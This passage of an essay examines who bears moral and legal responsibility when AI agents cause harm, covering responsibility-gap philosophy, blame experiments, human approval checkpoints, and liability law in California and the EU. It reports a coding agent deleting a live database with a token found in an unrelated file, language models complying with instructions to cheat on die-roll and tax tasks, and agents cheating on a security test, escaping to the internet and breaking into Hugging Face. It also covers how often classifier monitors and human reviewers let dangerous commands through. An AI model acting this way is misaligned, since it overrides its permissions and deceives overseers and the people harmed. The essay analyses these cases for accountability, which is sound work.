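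The **active responsibility gap** concerns the prevention of future harm. People who design or use AI may not recognise a duty to prevent harm, or may lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. Agents seem likely to widen this gap too. A customer who types a request for a refund has little reason to think about the seller, and the support-systems team can easily assume that the software is handling the details.

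A business could close some of these gaps without closing others. With good records, the marketplace might be able to explain every refund and still find that nobody was to blame for one of them.

### Which premise do the replies attack?

The simplest reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. The marketplace could not have foreseen the lamp refund, but it could have foreseen that an agent working from a policy file nobody checks would sometimes pay out wrongly. This reply accepts that nobody could predict the particular act, but rejects the first premise if that premise demands control over each act and not just over the risk. We already blame a driver who speeds past a school, even though she does not know which child she might hit, because she knows that speeding kills. Matthias was therefore too quick to dismiss statistics. He partly concedes this in his footnotes,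 where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings.

The reply fails where deploying the agent was not careless. If the marketplace had tested its agent well, kept the limit low and checked the file, and a strange error still got through, it would be hard to say what anyone did wrong. But such gaps also arise with ordinary technology. Matthias himself describes a remote-controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller similarly pointed out in 2016 that bridges occasionally collapse even though everybody took proper care. They consider this acceptable with AI too if the failure rate is as low as the technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible.

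Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming its conclusion, because nobody has yet settled what proper care for AI consists of. The objection has force for novel failures but less for the cases described so far, because we don't need a new theory of AI to see that someone should update a policy file.

Himmelreich (2019) disputes the second premise. He argues that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and suggests that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) similarly argues that programmers control when and how a weapon learns and can broadly predict its behaviour. The marketplace's support-systems team is in a similar position. It chose the agent's tools and can switch the agent off. Even without knowing which refunds the agent will make,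 it can predict that no automatic refund will reach £100.

The comparison with a commander is weaker for parties other than the marketplace. The customer controls only her own request, and the company that trained the model may not know that the marketplace exists. A commander also sends a weapon out to do harm, whereas the marketplace wants its agent to do none, so deciding to run the agent is not the same as deciding to cause a loss.

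Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology has not created a responsibility gap, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI and the optimists who want to bridge the gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technological entities. This challenges the first premise, which gives responsibility one fixed set of conditions, and the third, which puts machines wholly outside our practices. He is right that holding someone responsible involves more than blame. People also ask for explanations, demand changes and make amends, and much of that remains possible when nobody could have predicted the act. But extending these practices to cover every case may mean blaming people who do not deserve it, which is the injustice Matthias wanted to avoid.

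More recently, *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) called the gap a "mirage". It argues that because an AI system cannot bear responsibility, introducing one concentrates responsibility on designers, deployers and operators. The premise is the same as Matthias's third, and the conclusion does not follow from it. A sandstorm cannot bear responsibility either, but that does not make the rover's technician to blame. The paper is more convincing when it names duties, such as the operator's duty to verify the system's output, because a person can be at fault for neglecting them.

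Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps can exist, disputes none of the premises, and argues that some gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic, in that every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses carries a heavy burden afterwards. Handing such a choice to a machine may spare people that burden. A hospital with two patients and one ventilator might be such a case, though the patients' families might still want a person to answer for the decision. The argument does not apply to the lamp or to PocketOS, where a perfectly good option was available and nobody took it.

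The second premise is therefore the weakest part of the argument. It moves from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had enough control", but for most agents in business use somebody did have enough control, at least over what the agent could reach and how much it could do unchecked. A responsibility gap remains for harms that occur despite reasonable care, but it resembles the one we already accept for bridges and is smaller than the phrase "the AI did it" implies.

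### The "accountability vacuum"

Other writers think agents have created something worse. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, define the vacuum as a condition in which AI systems' capacity for consequential action outruns the means of attributing responsibility and of remedying harm. They give it three causes:

- **Distributed causation:** no single actor controlled every link in the chain.
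- **Execution velocity:** agents act faster than people can intervene.
- **Normative lacunae:** legal and ethical rules written for step-by-step human decisions have gaps where agents are concerned.

The first cause is the many-hands problem again. Speed is a more distinctive cause, as the PocketOS deletion illustrates. But the delay Railway later added suggests that execution is often fast because somebody designed it that way. Whether the law leaves a gap in responsibility depends on the country and the kind of claim. The law can sometimes require payment without finding anyone at fault.

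Medsker and Virmani do not claim that nobody is morally responsible. They object that "autonomous" can mean either working without step-by-step prompts or setting one's own moral law, and that companies can use this ambiguity to hide human choices. When an agent deletes a live system, they write, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. If so, "vacuum" is a slightly misleading term, because there are people to hold responsible but institutions lack a way to identify them and make them answer.

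They also overstate the point by treating everything a system appears to decide as an expression of objectives and limits that people chose. Nobody at PocketOS chose the deletion, although people there made choices that allowed it.

### Whom people blame

Ordinary people do blame somebody, sometimes the machine, whatever philosophers conclude. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with almost 700 online participants in the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story in which a user and an AI system both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without the user and without the AI.

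The researchers varied who chose the crime and who carried it out. These are the average blame ratings:

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hack and the AI carries it out | 87 | 47 |
| The user asks for money; the AI chooses to hack and does it | 50 | 74 |
| The AI orders the hack and a human carries it out | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money; a human chooses to hack and does it | 94 | 26 |

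Ratings of causation followed the same pattern. Participants seem to have blamed whoever chose the crime, and to have blamed the human more when both parties knowingly took part. Execution did not matter most, since the AI carried out the hack in the first story but did not receive the higher score. In the stories with an innocent request, though, whoever chose to hack also did the hacking, so those ratings do not separate the effect of carrying out the hack from the effect of choosing it. Letting the AI set the goal as well as the method made almost no difference.

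The fifth study came closer to isolating execution by describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that performed it. When the user's request was innocent, participants blamed the tool more than the model (79 versus 70). They rated the user's blame at 28, compared with 50 in the second study, which had presented the AI as a single system.

Adding a developer to the story had a similar effect. Participants treated the developer as a major cause whether it had skipped security tests or ignored their results. When the user's request was innocent, the user's ratings fell significantly, while the AI's hardly changed. These findings come from people's responses to variations on a story about one crime, so they may not apply to cases involving a lost database or a lamp.

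In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people are not allowed to blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases and divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant, judging a case of lost data, assigned the AI 65% of the fault "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". How much participants blamed the AI was at most weakly related to how much they saw a mind in the AI systems they use every day.

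The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share rose noticeably. Some of that rise is arithmetic, since the AI's share had to go to someone else. After allowing for this, the researchers found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers. One participant had first given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. With the AI excluded, the same participant gave the victim 25% and the user 45%, and reduced the deployer's share to 30%.

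Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". The term suggests that the AI's share of the fault belonged to the deployer, a view they use as a benchmark but don't fully commit to. They had no comparison group that divided the fault a second time without hearing about the law, so some of the shift may just be people changing their minds.

### How people shed responsibility

People can also distance themselves from a wrong before it happens. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, report 13 experiments, published in *Nature*. In the first, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a simple program to report for them. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they gave the instructions:

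- 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves.
- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number.
- About 50% were honest when they chose example data to train the program.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The last figure looks more dramatic than it is because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so somebody turning it at random would be honest about 14% of the time. Still, the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories. Their explanation is that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without explicitly asking for one.

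In later experiments, human agents or language models received written instructions. In the die-roll task, people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. But when told to cheat fully, models complied about 95% of the time with the die rolls and about 60% of the time in a task where participants could under-report income subject to a tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents complied only about 25% to 40% of the time, although refusing cost them money. An explicit prohibition at the end of the user's instructions was the most effective way to stop the models from cheating. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the rates for current agents may be quite different.

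A human subordinate can refuse an instruction, and a business may lose that safeguard without noticing when it replaces a clerk with an agent. Someone could also use the dial to create an apparent responsibility gap. A person who selects "maximize profit" has not told the program to lie, but when the task is to report die rolls, the program can increase the profit only by lying. The person could easily have foreseen the lie and is responsible for it under Matthias's own conditions.

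### Why the experiments do not settle who deserves blame

These findings can help a court anticipate how jurors will react, or help a designer avoid controls that make people comfortable cheating. Carro and Lagnado add that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so it is useful to know how ordinary people judge causation. Someone who shares Tigard's view of responsibility as a social practice might give public attitudes even more weight.

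The ratings show what participants think, but participants can be wrong. Porter and colleagues observe that people often don't distinguish causal from moral responsibility, which would explain why ratings of blame and causation rose and fell together in the hacking stories. Many participants also blamed the AI system, although the dominant view among philosophers is that an AI system cannot deserve blame. If that view is right, the high blame ratings are mistaken, however many people agree on them. Showing that the view is wrong would take a philosophical argument, which a survey does not provide.

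The ratings also depended on whether the researchers described the AI as one system or as two parts. Average blame for the user who innocently asked an AI to make money was 50 under one description and 28 under the other. The user did the same thing in both cases and had the same chance of foreseeing the hack, so the two ratings cannot both be what the user deserved.

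## Does a person who approves an agent's action take on responsibility for it?

If the lamp had cost £150, the harness would have held the refund until a supervisor clicked "approve". Many people would then expect her to answer for the refund. This view is attractive because she had the authority to refuse, the refund depended on her approval, and she can give the seller reasons for it. It is also convenient for businesses, which could make someone responsible for any action by requiring that person to approve it.

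Her click counts as a judgment under the definition given earlier, however little thought went into it. Whether she deserves blame for a bad refund is another matter. On Porter and colleagues' account, she must have been able in practice to act differently and to foresee the consequences. For someone reviewing an agent's proposals, that seems to require four things:

- She sees the actual action, including whatever would make it wrong.
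- She has the time and competence to assess it.
- She can refuse without penalty.
- She decides before the action takes effect.

These conditions can easily fail to hold. A screen that reads "Refund £150, within policy" doesn't show her that the holiday returns window has closed, which is the one fact she needs. If her manager counts how many refunds she clears in an hour, refusing lowers her count, because looking into a refund takes longer than approving it.

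A failed condition does not always excuse her. If she could have opened the current policy in a few seconds and didn't, she is at fault for not looking, though that is a lesser fault than knowingly approving a bad refund. Even if all four conditions hold, her approval doesn't release anyone else from responsibility, including the employee who left the old policy in the file.

### How carefully people check

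Over-reliance on machines is an old problem. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), who showed how people misuse or neglect automation when they misjudge how far to rely on it. It also cites Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who showed that people may accept an AI recommendation when checking it takes more effort than trusting it.

Governments have relied heavily on human reviewers. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them. He thought the policies could also do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their planned oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Green was writing about tools that advise officials, but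 an agent's reviewer has the same job, often with less time for each case.

The most detailed figures on agents come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the company's decision to have a classifier model, instead of the user, review each action by default. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission to take a single action. That figure proves little by itself, since most of those actions are presumably harmless and users are right to approve them.

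In a controlled study, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

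The testers worked in a test environment, and a developer with her own code at stake might read more carefully. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that "Confirmation fatigue is real" and that the classifier is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

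Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

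A reviewer isn't always excused because most people in her position would have missed the same thing. Most drivers speed, and we still blame them. But a driver can easily slow down, whereas it is hard to read the fifty-first prompt carefully after fifty harmless ones. When nearly everyone fails at a task, I think the larger share of the blame belongs to whoever set the task and relied on it, particularly if they had seen figures like these.

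### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can bear the blame despite having had limited control over what the system did. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A death in Tempe, Arizona, is close to what she described. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

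The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never identified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. The previous autumn, it had also reduced each car's crew from two people to one. It rarely checked whether the remaining person was watching the road, although it had the means to.

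The Board gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. A prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

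The case only partly fits Elish's description of a crumple zone, because Vasquez did have some control. Her job was to watch the road, and if she had been doing it she might have braked in time. But she alone faced criminal punishment, which does fit the description, since Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly and had then removed the colleague who might have helped. A business does something similar when it gives one supervisor hundreds of refunds to approve in a shift and names her in its reply to the seller.

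### Approving, permitting, interrupting and reviewing

Vasquez's task was to interrupt the car, and she had not approved anything it did. Interrupting and approving are different kinds of control, and they make a person answerable for different things.

Someone who approves a single action can fairly be held responsible for that action as it appeared on the screen. If a PocketOS developer had approved a request to delete "a staging volume", he would have been responsible for losing the staging data, but not for losing the live data unless he had reason to suspect the volume also held it.

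Someone who grants a standing permission hasn't seen the particular actions it will allow, so they are responsible for how wide it is and for the kinds of harm that a permission that wide makes likely. Many Claude Code users grant very wide permissions. Anthropic found that 49.5% of people actively using its command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking. It counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% with rules such as "run anything in Python", which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

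People also use automatic approval more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published before the change of default, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

These users chose to stop checking, so they bear some responsibility for what follows. That is harder to say of a user who has never opened the settings and whose agent now runs in auto mode because Anthropic made it the default. Anthropic chose to have its classifier judge commands, and it knows how often the classifier misses dangerous ones. It therefore bears more responsibility when one gets through than it did when users had to approve each command.

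Someone with the power to interrupt an agent is answerable for failing to stop what they noticed, or had a duty to notice, if they had time to act. Anthropic found that users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is one stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. The company takes the increase as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

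That is plausible, but many of the interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. When the company had Claude sort the reasons, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Being able to interrupt helps when an agent spends half an hour heading in the wrong direction, but it is nearly useless against a single destructive command, and it would be unfair to blame the person supervising for not being quick enough.

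Someone who reviews actions only afterwards cannot be to blame, as a reviewer, for the first harm. If the marketplace's reviewer reads last week's exchanges and overlooks the outdated returns window, she can fairly be held accountable for the refunds that go wrong next week. Her signature does not approve last week's refunds, though a business may be tempted to treat it as if it did. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a checkpoint placed after a payment "records consent too late".

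### The Minab strike

Military officers face the same question when software recommends targets. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) describes Maven as a decision-support program, so people formally made the targeting decisions.

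Accounts conflict on what part the software played in the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, relied on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blamed the analysts who build target lists years in advance, saying they had missed public information about the school and satellite images that showed new walls and a separate entrance. People would normally have reviewed the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to question it.

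According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's later investigation attributed a larger role to Maven. It reported that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it for attack, and that some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Work on target lists had once taken hours but now took minutes. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

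O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its own inquiry by 26 November. David Petraeus, a retired US general, has said he believes a person made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show how much blame the person deserves. An officer who saw only a military label and had minutes to check it would have had little chance of discovering the school. Someone who saw a warning that the intelligence was old, and disregarded it to save time, would have had a much better chance.

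### Where a human checkpoint is worth having

The figures from Claude Code could be read as a case for removing human approval altogether, because a person who clicks through the same prompts as the classifier adds almost nothing to it. In the study with the planted commands, testers refused only six of the 116 that the classifier let through.

There are still good reasons to keep people involved at some points. A supervisor may know that the holiday window has closed when no file records this. She may also refuse an instruction to cheat, as people did more often than models in Köbis and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

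Shi and DiFranzo argue that people who are constantly asked for approval get tired and start approving out of habit. They recommend focusing attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. Few of the 63 public documents and papers they audited made clear where an agent's checkpoints were.

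Irreversible steps seem rare enough for this to work. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person asked to approve only those would see about eight requests per thousand calls. The estimate is rough because Anthropic cannot see everything its customers' systems do with a call. At present, people seem to focus elsewhere, as some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones.

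It can be hard to tell in advance which steps are irreversible. For example, nothing in the PocketOS agent's command showed that its route to Railway lacked the dashboard's grace period. The company that carries out an action is often better able to tell whether it can be undone than the company that runs the agent. The company carrying out the action can also add a delay, as Railway later did, which needs nobody's attention unless something has gone wrong.

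When an agent's action affects outsiders, it matters who approves it. The customer would readily confirm her own £150 refund, but she cannot agree to it on behalf of the seller, who will lose the money. The reviewer must be someone who has a duty to consider the seller and nothing to gain from the payment.

Asking for approval less often is probably not enough, since even early in their sessions the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. The request also has to make people think. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but 3% of single actions. This shows they are willing to refuse when they engage with a request, though many of those refusals may be about taste and not danger. A refund screen could show the delivery date beside the seller's returns policy and make the supervisor choose a reason for paying.

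The marketplace could then test the arrangement as Anthropic's vendor did, by adding a few plainly wrong refunds to the queue and counting how many the supervisor stops. If she stops one in seven, her approval is a weak safeguard, and it would be unfair to hold her accountable for the other six.

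## Who is legally liable to the person harmed?

Someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. Even if they could, the agent would have no assets to pay damages. A few scholars have proposed making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Unless someone also gave the agent money to pay claims, this would mainly protect the businesses behind it from liability.

The claimant needs a person or company to sue and a legal ground for suing. Each ground requires the claimant to prove different things, so a claim based on the same facts can fail on one ground and succeed on another.

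### What the system said or agreed

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares to his grandmother's funeral. It told him that he could book at full price and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy required passengers to apply before flying. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts that a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him C$812.02. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument, which it said amounted to calling the chatbot a "separate legal entity", a phrase often wrongly attributed to the airline itself.

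Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, because a business that puts a system on its website to answer customers should expect them to believe the answers.

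Agents can also make contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds the condition that the electronic agent's action must be legally attributable to the person to be bound. The drafters had in mind ordering systems that followed fixed rules, whose actions were easy to attribute.

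In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge matters when a computer program makes a contract. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In 2017, after a fault on Quoine's side, the program sold the currency ether at about 250 times its market price, using a fallback price its programmer had written in. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. That argument required B2C2 to have known of the mistake. Because a program has no knowledge, the majority considered what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote it. He had not been planning to exploit an error, so Quoine lost.

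The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. Looking at the programmer's state of mind makes sense if he effectively chose the price in advance. If a language model had proposed the price, no programmer would have chosen it, so a court would need to look elsewhere, perhaps at whoever set the agent's limits.

Similar doubts arise when a consumer uses an agent to shop. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, whether the agent's purchases bind her will probably depend on how much authority she gave it, whether her set-up led the shop to believe it had more, and what confirmation steps were built in. The law firm adds that it is unclear whether she has agreed to terms only her agent has seen.

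These rules mostly help people who dealt with the business directly, such as the seller of the lamp. If her contract lets the marketplace deduct refunds only for returns within her own 30-day limit, the marketplace broke that contract when it took her £80. She would not have to prove that anyone was careless, or even mention AI. This claim is far better than any she could bring against the company that trained the model.

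### Negligence

A person who has no contract with the defendant will usually start with negligence, which requires showing that the defendant's carelessness caused the harm. With agents, it is often unclear what a careful person would have done. The 2024 paper *Position* suggests using technical research to answer this. Studies of how agents fail would help show which harms were foreseeable, and studies of remedies would show what a developer could reasonably have done. Anthropic's finding that testers rarely refused dangerous commands is evidence of this kind. A business that has read it will find it harder to argue that having a person click to approve a command was an adequate safeguard.

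The claimant normally has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A more serious obstacle, which is not specific to AI, is that American and English courts usually refuse negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from injury or property damage. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the area, because the leak had not damaged the businesses' property. Exceptions include careless statements like the one Moffatt relied on. But agents mostly handle refunds, bookings and orders, so much of the harm they do to strangers will be pure economic loss.

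### What AB 316 forbids

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (enacted by bill AB 316) has barred one possible defence to a negligence claim. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

The section expressly preserves the defendant's right to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to present evidence that another person or entity was at fault.

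Suppose that someone harmed by the PocketOS deletion sued the company behind Cursor in California. The company could not answer that the agent had deleted the volume on its own initiative and that the loss was therefore not the company's doing. It could still argue that:

- Railway's practice of storing backups inside the volume caused most of the loss;
- nobody could have foreseen that the agent would find so powerful a token in an unrelated file;
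- PocketOS was careless to leave the token there.

The second argument, "we could not have foreseen that the AI would do this", is close to the forbidden one, "the AI did this by itself". Both may rest on the same evidence, that nobody told the agent to delete anything. The difference is that the claimant can answer the foreseeability argument with reports of similar deletions, and the court can ask what precautions those reports should have prompted. Matthias's argument that nobody can predict a learning machine's particular acts will probably reappear in court as a defence that the harm was unforeseeable.

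AB 316 is a modest law that creates no new ground for suing, and the claimant still has to prove every element of negligence. The Senate Rules Committee found no case in which a defendant had succeeded with the argument the law bans. The bill's opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet, feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, and amendments in September 2025 spelled out which defences remain available. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, calls it "a simple but powerful guardrail", though "powerful" overstates its effect.

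AB 316 also covers only some defendants. Srinivasan (2026) points out that it assumes a simple chain in which one party develops a system, another deploys it and a third directs it. Railway did not develop, modify or use the agent that sent it the deletion command, so under the section's wording it could still blame the agent. And if a marketplace's agent asks a warehouse company's agent to cancel a shipment, it is debatable whether the marketplace has "used" the second agent.

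### Product liability in the EU

The EU has done more to make claims easier. Its Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It expressly counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet.

"Manufacturer" covers whoever develops the product, whoever sells it under their own name, and whoever develops it for their own use. If the marketplace had built its own refund agent, it could be a manufacturer as well as the deployer. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and a model inside an agent product looks like a component. A business that only uses an agent it has bought is not liable under the directive, though it may be under national negligence law.

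A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. According to the directive's recitals, which guide courts in interpreting it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker of Matthias's adaptive lift could no longer escape liability by showing that the lift had changed its own settings.

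Even so, the executive stuck on the 34th floor would get nothing for the missed meeting, because the directive covers few kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological damage;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that nobody uses for professional purposes.

Under the directive, only human beings can claim, and pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves. PocketOS would have no claim because it is a company and used its database for professional purposes. The people who arrived to collect cars lost only bookings and time, which would not be enough either. If the agent had deleted somebody's family photographs, the directive would apply unless the owner could restore them from a backup at no cost.

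ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) illustrates the gap with JPMorgan, which makes clients bear the losses their AI agents cause. The directive forbids contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, but only for the harms it covers, which do not include lost money.

#### How the directive eases the burden of proof

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would often be hopeless for someone who has never seen the agent's instructions or logs, so the directive helps in several ways:

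1. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm in ordinary use. A product without the logging that the law requires falls under the first of these.
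3. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The recitals add that she does not have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from this rule.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The fourth will probably matter most for agents, because even complete logs may not show why a model proposed a particular action. National courts often require a high degree of probability, so "likely" is an easier standard for the claimant to meet.

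Manufacturers keep some defences, including that the defect could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. A company might use this defence for a new kind of agent failure, and the court would have to reconcile it with the recital on unexpected behaviour. The defence should weaken quickly, since the first published report of a failure makes later failures of the same kind discoverable. Manufacturers cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if it came from software, or from missing safety updates, under their control. A warning is also not enough to make an unsafe product safe.

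#### When the rules start

The directive applies to products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on 9 December covered by neither this directive nor the old one. Agents already on sale stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies one can make it a new product. Replacing the underlying model might well count as such a modification.

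Each member state has to write the rules into its own law, and not all have done so. Covington (2025), a law firm's survey updated in August 2026, listed Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted laws and eight other countries as having published bills. Germany, one of the eight, had a parliamentary vote scheduled for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release of 9 October confirms that parliament passed the law (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). As of 4 December, the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

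The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Until Austria acts, its courts can only interpret the existing statute in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. National laws also differ in substance. For example, Germany keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Finland's draft omits it.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, a companion law for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A person harmed by a careless deployer therefore depends on national negligence rules, without the help that the Product Liability Directive gives in claims against manufacturers.

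In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses this gap and the case for a new EU law. The interview also covers harm that occurs during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Product Liability Directive would be little use to a victim of such an event, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had not put the product on the market or into service. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Parliament's centrist parties disagree about new rules. One Green member argued that "we never call it innovative" when a phone charger explodes.

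In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot to go ahead where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The EU directive also excludes mere information. This distinction should favour people harmed by agents, because their complaint is usually about what the software did rather than what it said.

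### A vendor as its customers' representative

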